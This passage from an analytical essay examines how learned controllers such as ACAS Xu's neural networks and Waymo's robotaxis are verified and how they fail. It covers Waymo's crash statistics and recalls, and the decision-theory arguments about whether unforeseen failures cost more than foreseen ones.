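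After the last round, the simulated collision risk was 59% lower than with TCAS. There were 59% fewer alerts (the body of the paper gives 50%) and 28% fewer disruptive ones, which tell a pilot to climb or descend. Near collisions that the system itself caused fell by half. The number of alerts that later had to be strengthened rose by 6%. These results come from simulations in 2013 and don't directly measure performance in airline service.

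In 2015, MIT Lincoln Laboratory expected ACAS Xa standards to appear in 2018 and more than 30,000 aircraft to carry the system eventually. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe it as an international standard. Work continued with EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022). None of these documents shows how many airliners carry it in 2026 or how it has performed in service.

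### Compressing the table into neural networks

ACAS Xu, the version for drones, can advise turns as well as climbs and descents. Turns depend on more variables, which makes the table much larger. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) started with a table of 120 million states and five scores for each, one per possible piece of advice. The table took up more than 2 GB, even after engineers had cut the original by a factor of 180. Certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive, so the researchers wanted a replacement that would run on existing ones, which meant less than about 120 MB. Their neural network needed 2.4 MB.

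The network was trained to reproduce the table's scores, with a heavier penalty for errors that could change which advice ranked first. In states where the table advised a turn, the network gave the same advice as the table 90–94% of the time when trained with this penalty, compared with 72–74% when trained with an ordinary one.

A single large network took 50 times as long to run as the table, so Julian and colleagues replaced it with 45 small ones. In 10 million simulated encounters, the small networks at first had 1.85 near collisions per 10,000, compared with 1.47 for the table. One cause was a value in the table that jumped between neighbouring states, which a continuous network reproduces badly. The researchers removed the jump from the training data and put it back afterwards with an explicit formula. After one more change to the training, the rate was 1.45, about the same as for the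 table, although the networks reversed their advice slightly more often. The researchers say that even millions of simulations cannot guarantee correct behaviour in every state.

### What Reluplex proved

A small network can be easier to check than it looks from its formula. Each of the 45 networks has 300 internal units that compute $\max(0, x)$, so each unit is either off and outputs zero, or on and outputs its input. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the whole network is a linear formula, and standard methods can tell whether any input that produces that pattern breaks a given requirement.

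For example, take a network with two units and the output

$$y = \max(0, x) - \max(0, x - 1)$$

and the requirement that $y$ never exceeds 1. If both units are off, $y$ is 0. If only the first is on, $x$ lies between 0 and 1, and $y$ equals $x$. If both are on, $y$ is 1. The fourth pattern, with only the second unit on, would need $x$ to be at most 0 and at least 1, so it cannot occur. Those four cases prove the requirement for every possible $x$, which no number of tests could do.

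With 300 units, there are about $10^{90}$ on-off patterns. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that avoids trying most of them. It leaves the units undecided at first and splits the problem into on and off cases only when it has to. Splitting on about a tenth of the units often settled the rest.

They tested ten properties, some on nearly all the networks and others on just one. The results were mixed:

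- Two properties said that the networks never report "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. Both held on all 42 networks tested.
- A limit on the score for "clear of conflict" when a slower aircraft is far away held on 41 networks. The program ran out of time on the other four.
- A related property failed on 35 networks. The researchers later judged this acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice.
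- Of six properties tested on one network each, four held. One was that a nearby aircraft approaching from the left leads to the advice "strong right".
- The program ran out of time on one of the remaining two and found that the other failed. The failure was a real disagreement with the table, which simulations had also found.

The proofs have a technical gap, because the program rounds numbers as it calculates and Katz and colleagues do not guarantee that rounding never affects a result. More importantly, each proof covers every input in its range, but only for a property someone has thought to write down. The properties also concern single pieces of advice. Julian and Kochenderfer call them "only sanity checks", because they do not guarantee that aircraft following the advice for a minute will stay apart.

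### Following the advice through an encounter

A *closed-loop* analysis includes the aircraft as well as the controller, so it accounts for how each piece of advice changes the situation in which the next is given. Julian and Kochenderfer combined network checkers with limits on how fast aircraft can turn or accelerate, and proved two simplified systems safe within those limits. In the system that advised turns, both aircraft flew at fixed speeds.

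Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the 45 prototype networks over their whole range of speeds. They made the problem easier for the networks by assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience to the networks' advice and another aircraft that flies straight. They also rounded the positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks. With rounded inputs, a network behaves like a large table, so a computer can run it on every possible input. They then worked backwards from every near collision to look for encounters that could have led to it, and replayed any they found on the original networks without rounding.

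Bak and Tran usually found a near collision within a minute. In some cases, a slow aircraft began its turn too late to escape a fast one. In another, the aircraft was already moving out of the other's path when the networks turned it back. In yet another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right one a few seconds before the near collision, just as the angle to the other aircraft passed from −180° to 180°. These angles are the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the failure.

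Random testing was much less effective than the backward search. In 150 million simulated encounters with changing vertical separation, it found only about seven near collisions, all with the drone flying at 343 ft per second or slower. The backward search found one at 964 ft per second. For speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 ft per second, the researchers proved the rounded version safe by checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. They analysed only the networks, so their results do not show how many of the failures came from compression and how many the original table would share.

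### Falling back on the table

*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* proposes keeping part of the table as a backup for the network. The designers divide the possible inputs into boxes whose corners are neighbouring points in the table. For each box, they check whether the network can give any advice that the table could not give there. If it can, the aircraft stores that part of the table and uses it instead of the network whenever the inputs fall in that box.

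They tried this with 304,000 boxes, covering two aircraft at the same height and fixed speeds. A fast, approximate checker took about 15 minutes, and exact tools, including Reluplex, needed another two days or more for the boxes it could not settle. For two newly trained sets of networks, roughly 170 boxes failed, taking up about 4 kB, compared with 974 kB for the older networks. Covering all speeds would require 36.8 million boxes, or about eight months of computing at the same rate on the same machine. The designers argue that the speeds they chose are usually the worst case. Pagetti (2023) presents the fallback as part of continuing research in Toulouse.

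At least for the speeds checked, this design gives engineers a complete list of the places where the network may depart from the table, and a remedy for each. That comes close to a full list of the learned policy's possible failures, but it leaves out errors in the table itself. If the table gives bad advice because its model of pilots is wrong, the network will copy the advice and the check will not catch the error.

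At each step, engineers specified the advice less directly. They wrote rules for TCAS, models and cost functions for ACAS X, and for the networks they also chose training penalties and properties to prove. This made failures harder to find by reading, although reading the rules had not been enough to prevent the reversal flaw in TCAS. Whether failures also became harder to list depended on how much of the resulting system engineers could check. They could check every entry in the table and, with more work, every region of the input space for a network with five inputs.

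Larger networks are harder to check. Katz and colleagues show that checking even simple properties is NP-complete, so all known methods can take a very long time in the worst case. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the approach to convolutional networks, which are often used for images. Even if checking were faster, the properties to check would still have to be defined, and pedestrians, like stop signs, are hard to define in pixels.

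## What driverless cars show about average safety and new failures

The drone networks imitated a table, so engineers could compare the two region by region. City driving has no such table, and the evidence about driverless cars comes mostly from crashes and odd incidents on public roads. That evidence concerns two different replacements. Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, replaces human drivers with machines in the robotaxis it runs in US cities. Engineers may also replace a robotaxi's hand-written planning code with a learned planner. Crash comparisons with human drivers are evidence only about the first replacement, since a human driver is not a fixed mechanism and a robotaxi could crash less often than people do with either kind of planner.

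### Modular, hybrid and end-to-end designs

A modular system divides driving into stages. Perception software turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects and lanes. Prediction software estimates where other road users will go. A planner then chooses a path and a speed, and a controller works the steering and brakes. Trained networks have handled perception for years, but programmers traditionally wrote the planner by hand, using rules as well as penalties for things like hard braking.

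In an end-to-end system, one network goes from the sensor readings to a path, or straight to a steering angle. Bojarski and colleagues at Nvidia (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, trained a network to turn the image from one front camera into steering commands by copying human drivers. If $g_\theta$ is the part of a network that interprets the scene and $h_\phi$ is the part that chooses the action, this kind of training looks for

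$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\; \sum_i \ell\bigl(h_\phi(g_\theta(x_i)),\, a_i\bigr)$$

where $x_i$ is a recorded scene, $a_i$ is what the human driver did, and $\ell$ measures the difference between the network's action and the human's. In the traditional modular system, engineers adjust $\theta$ until $g$ labels objects correctly, and write $h$ themselves.

The choice between a modular system and a single network affects what engineers can find out after an incident. If a modular car drives through a row of cones, engineers can check whether the cones are on its list of detected objects. The fault is in perception if they are missing, and in a later stage otherwise. A single network may produce no such list. But a list also leaves out information. A planner that receives only a pedestrian's position and speed cannot take into account that the pedestrian is looking at a phone.

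Many designs are hybrids. A trained planner may propose several paths, with hand-written code rejecting the unsafe ones. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) keeps separate modules but trains them together, so that training also adjusts tracking and prediction to reduce errors in the final path. "End-to-end" therefore describes how engineers trained a system, and they may still be able to inspect parts of it.

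### Reasons for learning the planner, and for mixing

Tesla made the switch most abruptly. In version 12 of Full Self-Driving, which a human driver must supervise, one network trained on millions of video clips replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city streets, according to the release notes. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the software's development, explained in a 2025 public post that Tesla switched because programmers find it very hard to write down the trade-offs people make on the road, such as whether to cross briefly into an empty oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. He wrote that they also struggle to define what information the perception software should pass to the planning software.

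Hawke and colleagues at the British company Wayve had made a similar case in *Reimagining an Autonomous Vehicle* (2021). They argue that the usual division of driving into stages rests on decades-old assumptions, and that a system that learns to drive from data should be easier to extend to new places.

Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems to carmakers, has argued for keeping the parts separate. *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, by two of its leaders, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), describes cases in which end-to-end training needs exponentially more examples to reach very high accuracy. Roughly, suppose the right action depends on ten yes-or-no facts about a scene. A modular system can learn each fact separately, from examples where it is true and examples where it is false, which makes 20 cases to cover. A programmer can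 then write the rule that combines the facts. A network that had to see every combination would need examples of 1,024 cases. Real networks generalise across combinations, so the gap is usually much smaller, but nobody can be sure which rare combinations they get wrong.

Mobileye has also pointed out that the way people commonly drive is not always correct. Many people roll through stop signs, so engineers who train a network on human driving have to decide which examples to remove. To do this, they use some of the rules they no longer write into the car.

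Waymo has moved towards learned control but does not rely on it alone. In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), its researchers Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale reported that copying 30 million examples of human driving was not enough to produce a planner that could handle a real car. They had to add artificial examples in which the car had drifted off course, and penalties for collisions and leaving the road. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model that engineers can train end to end, but that also outputs objects and road features in a form they can inspect. Separate software on the car checks the paths the model generates.

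Simulations allow a more direct comparison between planners. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner et al., 2023) tested several on recorded city scenes in which the other cars reacted to the planner's driving. Its hand-written planner tried 15 simple ways of following the lane, simulated each a few seconds ahead and took the best. It scored about 92 out of 100, while the learned planners scored between about 50 and 72. The learned planners were generally better at predicting what the human driver had done, but this was a poor guide to how well they drove. *CarPlanner* (2025) reported a planner trained by reinforcement learning that beat the best rule-based ones on the same dataset.

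It is therefore plausible that learned planners are better on average, though the evidence is recent and comes largely from simulation. Tesla's crash figures for Full Self-Driving can't settle the question because they reflect both a learned system and the human supervising it. Waymo's figures cover cars with no human driver, but those cars combine learned parts with checks, so the figures don't isolate the effect of learned control either.

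### Crash rates against human drivers

Waymo's researchers compare the number of crashes per mile with a human benchmark. If the fleet has $n$ crashes of some kind in $m$ million miles, and human drivers would have $b$ per million miles, the reduction is

$$R = 1 - \frac{n/m}{b}$$

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) made this calculation in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. They counted only miles driven with nobody behind the wheel, through January 2025. They took Waymo's crash data from the reports that companies must send to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). They based the human benchmark on police crash records, matched to Waymo's vehicle types, road types and locations.

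The largest reduction was in injury-causing crashes between vehicles at intersections, which were 96% less frequent than the benchmark (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Those that set off an airbag were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). Waymo's summary of the study gives reductions of 92% for crashes that injured pedestrians, and 82% each for cyclists and motorcyclists. Crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse were 85% less frequent. None of the 11 crash types showed a statistically significant increase.

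The figure for serious injuries is less certain than the others because such crashes are rare. Suppose the benchmark predicts 13 of them and the fleet has two. The reduction is 85%, but chance has a large effect on counts this small, so the 95% interval runs from about 44% to 98%. More driving narrows this range. By September 2026 Waymo was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Rivers (2026) repeats this figure in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

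Critics of the comparison object that most of the researchers work for Waymo, which also supplies the mileage, and that the benchmark depends on an estimate of crashes not reported to the police. NHTSA puts these at about 32% of human drivers' injury crashes, so the researchers raise the human rate to include them. Without that correction, an 80% reduction would shrink to about 71%, a noticeable difference but far too small to reverse the result.

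A more serious objection, made by Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, is that the human average includes drunk and reckless drivers, whereas a machine ought to match a careful one. The average also includes people in old cars, which a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re (Di Lillo et al., 2024) took into account. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general, and 90% fewer than recent models with modern safety equipment. Nobody has an equally good benchmark for sober, attentive drivers. But if half of all human injury crashes involved drunk or reckless driving, an 80% reduction would still be 60% after excluding those crashes and keeping the mileage the same.

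The results also provide little evidence about deaths, which are too rare to measure in so few miles, or about freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo began offering public freeway rides in November 2025, about nine months after the study's data ended. A low injury rate on city streets is good evidence of what some regulators call a positive risk balance there, but no one measured it on freeways.

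### School buses

A collision count also leaves out dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a collision. Much of this behaviour appears in Waymo's recalls. A recall of a driverless car is usually a formal notice of a safety defect, and the fix may be a remote software update.

| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | Remedy when filed |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped, then drove past too early | Software update, complete |
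| Flooded roads, 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for deep water but did not stop | Limits on where and when to drive |
| Freeway construction, 2026 | 3,871 | Drove into construction zones at speed | Software update |
| Closed freeway lanes, 2026 | 4,488 | Entered and followed closed lanes | No freeway driving, final fix pending |
| Police hand signals, 2026 | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped | Software update, complete |

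The school-bus fault has the clearest explanation. US drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. Waymo's cars also had an older feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo wrote for the regulator, describes how the two came into conflict:

1. A software release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. Most of the fleet had it by mid-September.
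2. After the change, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes classified itself as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
3. The older feature then made it drive on to get out of the way, although the bus still had its lights flashing or its arm out.

The feature had caused no such trouble before the predictions changed. Waymo recorded the first known case on September 22, found the cause in October, and sent a correction to the whole fleet between November 5 and 17. By then its cars had received 12 citations, but no collisions occurred.

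The citations were very rare relative to the miles driven. NHTSA estimated in October 2025 that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. At that pace, it would have covered some 17 million miles between the broad release and the last citation, on November 14, or about 1.4 million miles per citation. But hardly any of those miles were beside a stopped school bus, so the rate per bus encountered, which is what matters for a child crossing the road, must have been far higher.

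Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents that November and wanted the cars kept away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times. Some of these incidents may have involved cars still waiting for the update, but that explanation became weaker as reports continued. The NTSB opened its own investigation, which covers incidents on January 12 and 14, 2026.

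In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the remedy had worked (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents came after Waymo had finished the update. Austin's schools had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's six. In one of these, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. NHTSA has not yet determined whether the later incidents have the same cause as the earlier ones. Waymo replied that its cars have had no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

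### Flooded roads and closed freeway lanes

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The car's perception had therefore worked, at least in part, and the error came in a later step. That day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads that were likely to flood, but it still had no final fix when it filed the report in May.

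In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists one car on April 11 and five on April 19 that drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the fleet received information about closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, put more weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The company restricted freeway driving again, sent out new software from June 16, and began to return to freeways on June 25.

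The problem recurred in the autumn. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a recall report, filed in November, that lists at least eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6. On November 6, Waymo updated the software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", but on November 9 three more cars entered freeway lanes that workers had closed with cones. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from any of these incidents.

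The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways starting November 11 and announced the ban on November 17. It found an "imminent hazard to public safety", saying the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. Paoletto reports that the DMV also cited an incident on Highway 280 in San Francisco, where a Waymo car tried to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic. To return to the freeways, Waymo must show its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. Waymo also stopped freeway trips in the rest of the country. It had been offering them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

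Waymo filed two recalls on November 19, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo was still working on a remedy. The other concerned police officers and emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo finished the update for that problem on November 6.

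### How unusual the failures were

Any driving instructor would have listed school buses, floods, roadworks and police signals as hazards, and Waymo's engineers had clearly written or trained some response to each. But the triggers for the cars' failures were much harder to list. Few people would have guessed that how well a car predicted other drivers' intentions could affect whether it left a school bus too soon.

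People also make some of these mistakes. Surveys of US school-bus drivers suggest that people illegally pass stopped buses tens of millions of times a year, and drivers regularly drown after driving into floodwater. But driverless cars make these mistakes in less familiar ways. A person who has already stopped for a school bus seldom drives off again out of courtesy to the bus driver, and seven people in one metropolitan area would rarely steer between the same kind of cones on the same day.

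Those seven cars show how vehicles in a fleet can fail together. Waymo recorded 13 construction-zone incidents in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18. If they had occurred independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one day with seven or more would have been about one in 300,000. Like boilers running one policy, the cars shared their software's gaps, and they may also have met the same closure. Human drivers can also follow one another into a badly marked lane, but they don't all tend to miss the same things.

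This clustering makes repairs difficult to judge. Three incidents on November 9 show that the update three days earlier had not removed the problem, but they might reflect a single unusual closure, so the update may still have helped. After the June recall, Koopman was already arguing in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that the company had a pattern of quick remedies that did not last. The school-bus and freeway records support this criticism, although Waymo's recall reports show that the company found some faults through its own monitoring.

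The lack of collisions is only partly reassuring. If one closed-lane incident in ten ended in a collision, a run of 11 without any would still happen about 31% of the time. The DMV did not wait for an injury before acting, and it could not have used the crash statistics to decide whether to act. A fleet can injure far fewer people than human drivers do and still be unsafe around road workers, or any other group that makes up a tiny share of the people it passes.

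Waymo's reports do not identify a trained component as the cause of any of the five recalls. The school-bus fault could have occurred in a program written entirely by hand. It resembles the trouble with TCAS, where correcting one part of the logic had unexpected effects elsewhere. Engineers could trace the school-bus fault to a change in prediction and an older feature because those were separate enough to examine. The cause might have been much harder to find in a single network, which is a point in favour of Mobileye's and Waymo's mixed designs whether or not they fail less often.

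Waymo could also keep its cars out of situations they handled badly, because it owns the cars and controls where they drive. No regulator can keep human drivers who ignore cones off every freeway at once. But someone at Waymo has to recognise the situation and accept the lost service. Waymo restricted driving on flood-prone roads within a day, but eight weeks passed between the first known school-bus case and the last car's update, and the cars kept encountering school buses throughout that time.

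## Whether an unforeseen failure costs more than a foreseen one

Waymo's low injury rate suggests an objection to the premise that an unlisted failure is worse than a listed one. A pedestrian with a broken leg is no better off because engineers had listed that kind of collision in advance. On this view, devices should be compared only by their *expected harm*, which is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. If two devices cause the same expected harm, a regulator who prefers the familiar one would presumably still prefer it if it did slightly more. If the unfamiliar device would kill 100 people a year and the regulator would accept 2% more harm from the familiar one, two more people would die each year, and the only benefit would be comfort.

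Ordinary decision theory supports this objection. Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* explains that people who maximise expected utility (the probability-weighted average value of the possible outcomes) give a catastrophe no weight beyond its effect on that average. A defender of the premise must therefore show either that counting failures understates the harm done by unlisted ones, or that something besides expected harm matters.

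### Preparations

Engineers can prepare for a failure they expect. Suppose device A fails on one demand in 1,000, and preparations such as drills, spare parts and backup equipment stop 90% of the harm. Device B fails on one demand in 2,000, but the preparations stop only 10% of the harm because nobody foresaw how it would fail. If the harm from a failure without any preparations counts as 1, the expected harm per demand is

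$$\text{A: } \frac{1}{1{,}000}\times 0.1 = \frac{1}{10{,}000} \qquad\qquad \text{B: } \frac{1}{2{,}000}\times 0.9 = \frac{4.5}{10{,}000}$$

B fails half as often as A but does 4.5 times the harm. To match A, B would have to fail only once in 9,000 demands, or the preparations would have to prevent 80% of the harm from its failures.

A regulator who compared only the failure rates would choose the wrong device. But the calculation doesn't refute the objection, because A's whole advantage is lower expected harm once the preparations are included. Choosing A saves lives, and familiarity matters only because it made the preparations possible. In the algebra for the boiler fleet, $k$ is 9 in this case, meaning that an unlisted failure does nine times as much harm as a listed one.

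For many machines, 10% is too pessimistic. A boiler's relief valve opens at 15 psig whether the burner kept firing because of a jumper wire or because a learned policy misread the weather. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, write that traditional methods of reducing risk require engineers to identify hazards, which lie in a system's surroundings. Engineers can therefore do much of this work with a list of effects, even if they don't know the triggers. The boiler policy has few possible effects, so its $k$ could be close to 1. A robotaxi can affect the people around it in many more ways, so its $k$ is probably higher.

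### Operators who take over

A common way to prepare for failure is to have a person ready to take control. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argues that automation makes this person's job harder. Manual skills fade without use, so a once-expert operator who has spent months watching a screen may make the process oscillate when taking over. Operators who ran a plant by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone who has to step in suddenly has no time for that. When little happens on a display, even highly motivated people can't monitor it effectively for more than about half an hour. An automatic controller may also compensate for a growing fault, hiding it until it is too late to correct.

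These effects can cancel out much of the benefit of a lower failure rate. Suppose an old controller fails ten times a year, and its well-practised operators prevent harm in 95% of cases. A new one fails once a year, but its operators have had little practice and prevent harm in only 60% of cases. Harmful failures then fall by only 20%, from 0.5 to 0.4 a year, even though total failures fall by 90%.

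Bainbridge was writing about conventional automation, and a very reliable PID loop could have the same effect. Unlisted failures are also harder to train for, because no simulator can reproduce an unknown fault and operators can practise only general strategies. Operators also learn how a machine usually behaves, but this helps only if they have understood the behaviour correctly and it stays the same. The operator in Tyler, for example, had come to believe that the Therac-25's frequent stops were harmless. If engineers retrain a policy every month, even correct knowledge may soon be out of date.

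People can also improvise, which a fixed procedure cannot do. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) calls the variability of human performance an indispensable asset, and it is presumably most valuable when nobody foresaw the failure. Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems fail obviously, and suggests that the most successful ones may need the greatest investment in operator training. Any comparison with the old mechanism should include the cost of that training.

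### Copies that fail together

In one of the two fleets of 1,000 boilers described earlier, boilers fail independently, about one a year across the fleet. In the other, all the boilers fail on a single night once in 1,000 years. If local repair crews can fix 50 boilers a day, a building whose boiler fails alone is cold for one day, but after the joint failure the last 50 buildings are cold for 20 days. Over 1,000 years, the first fleet would cause about 1,000 cold days, summed over all buildings, and the second about 10,500.

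The number of failures is the same, but the harm is ten times greater because the crews can't keep up. Hospital beds, spare parts and emergency housing can run out in the same way. An expected-harm calculation accounts for these shortages if the analyst estimates the harm from a joint failure directly instead of multiplying the harm from a single failure by 1,000.

If crews from other cities could fix every boiler within a day, both fleets would average one cold day a year and differ only in how the harm was spread. Many people feel that concentrated harm is worse. Stefánsson gives the example of the Kaprun train accident, which killed 155 people and led to two days of national mourning in Austria. The country's 552 road deaths in 2010 led to no national mourning, and people had seen the steady fall in road deaths as good news.

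In another of Stefánsson's examples, a remote village has two doctors. Under one option, exactly one of them will die. Under the other, either both will die or neither will, with equal probability. The expected number of deaths is one in each case, but the village would struggle to attract new doctors, so losing both could be much more than twice as bad as losing one. This seems a good reason to avoid the gamble, but it depends on harm to the patients, and a full calculation would include that harm as well as the doctors' deaths.

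Concentrated harm is sometimes better than dispersed harm, as in an example from the economist Thomas Schelling that Rheinberger and Treich (2016) recall in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*. A family of four must fly and knows that one of four planes is defective. If they fly separately, one of them will be on the defective plane, and the others will lose a relative if it crashes. If they fly together, each person's risk is the same, but any of them is much less likely to be left grieving.

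Rheinberger and Treich reviewed surveys and found more evidence against a general aversion to catastrophes than for it. In a London survey, 20% of respondents agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single Underground accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. In a study of road accidents, Rheinberger estimated that people weighted an accident with $d$ deaths roughly as $d^{0.84}$, so one accident killing six people counted about as much as 4.5 accidents killing one person each.

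There are exceptions. *Equity and Public Risk* reports a survey in which most people preferred the certain death of one unidentified person to a small independent risk for everyone, which could have caused many deaths at once. Rheinberger and Treich put the majority at 100 of 118 people, but in a later replication 42 of 53 chose the independent risks. A group of 22 senior French officials was strongly averse to catastrophes, although their responsibility for local safety may have affected their answers.

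Surveys about hypothetical deaths give little support to an extra penalty for concentrated harm, though they can't settle what a regulator should do. Correlated failure does serious harm when the loss is large enough to overwhelm the people who would repair it. Once the analyst has counted that harm, any further penalty is a value judgement that many people apparently reject.

### Not knowing the failure rate

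Engineers often know the failure rate of a cut-out to within a small factor, while their estimate for a new learned policy may be little better than a guess. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, pointed out that a business can treat its losses as a fixed cost if it knows the probability of each outcome, because the losses average out over many ventures. The owner of cut-outs with a well-measured failure rate can do this. Econlib's *Risk versus Uncertainty, or Mr. Slate versus Great-Aunt Matilda* quotes Knight's proposal to use "risk" for measurable uncertainty and "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind. But Knight conceded, in a passage that Econlib reproduces, that the distinction makes no difference to conduct when only a single case is involved.

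Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that people's choices often depend on whether they know the probabilities. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Another holds 100 balls, all red or black, in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red from the known urn than from the unknown one, which suggests they think the unknown urn has fewer than 50 red balls. But they would also rather bet on black from the known urn, which suggests they think the unknown urn has more than 50 red balls. No single probability fits both choices. They are avoiding *ambiguity*, a lack of reliable information about the probabilities.

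Ellsberg proposed a rule that describes such choices. In terms of harm, a person judges each option by

$$\rho \times \text{best estimate} + (1-\rho) \times \text{worst reasonable estimate}$$

where $\rho$ is the person's confidence in the best estimate, from 0 to 1, and the lowest total wins. Suppose a cut-out is known to fail on 1 demand in 1,000. The best estimate for a learned policy is 0.5 failures per 1,000 demands, but a rate as high as 5 would not be surprising. If a failure of either does the same harm, the rule favours the policy only when $0.5\rho + 5(1-\rho)$ is less than 1, which requires $\rho$ to be above 0.89. If further evidence brought the worst reasonable rate down to 1.2, any $\rho$ above 0.29 would be enough.

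The main objection, which Ellsberg gives to an imaginary critic, is that the rule counts the bad possibilities twice. The best estimate of 0.5 might come from a 92% chance that the true rate is 0.1 and an 8% chance that it is 5. The bad possibility has already raised the estimate fivefold, and the rule then adds it again. Ellsberg's imaginary chooser replies that the best estimate rests on very little evidence. When the stakes are high, it is sensible to prefer an option whose expected result depends less on which estimate is right.

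Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that ambiguity aversion leads to behaviour few people would defend. In one example, an urn holds 40 black balls and 80 others that are red or yellow in an unknown proportion. An ambiguity-averse person prefers a bet on "red or yellow" to a bet on "black or yellow", because the first has a known chance of two in three. Someone then offers to tell them whether the drawn ball is yellow. If it isn't, the preferred bet becomes a bet on red, whose chance could be as low as zero, and the rejected bet becomes a bet on black, whose chance is at least one in three. The person would then want to switch. If they foresee this, they may refuse to hear the information, even though it is free and true. A boiler owner who reasoned this way might refuse to read a free test report.

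Al-Najjar and Weinstein reject the argument that refusing information is a reasonable way to hold oneself to a plan, as a smoker does by throwing away cigarettes. They argue that people can change how they think about an urn, whereas a smoker can't reason away an addiction. They accept caution when someone else can manipulate the odds. This could matter to a boiler owner whose failure data come from a vendor that chose which tests to publish, though the owner could also respond by raising the estimated risk of failure.

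Al-Najjar and Weinstein make a strong case against using ambiguity aversion as a general rule, especially for decisions that put other people at risk. Rheinberger and Treich also cite experiments in which people tended to seek ambiguity rather than avoid it when they faced losses or unlikely events. Ellsberg claimed only that nobody had shown ambiguity aversion to be irrational. He warned that it favours the status quo even when the status quo is very risky, and that confidence in a familiar activity may come from ignoring some of its dangers. The Therac-25's safety analysts were confident because they ignored some of the machine's dangers.

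Uncertainty about the rate can also be a reason to try the learned policy. Suppose the fixed controls cost 10 a year, while the learned policy has a two in three chance of costing 5 and a one in three chance of costing 20. Both average 10. If a short trial on a few boilers could show which cost was correct, the owner could keep the policy if it cost 5 and go back to the fixed controls if it cost 20, and the expected yearly cost would fall to about 6.7. This works only if the owner can go back and the trial can reveal the difference.

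### Repair and blame

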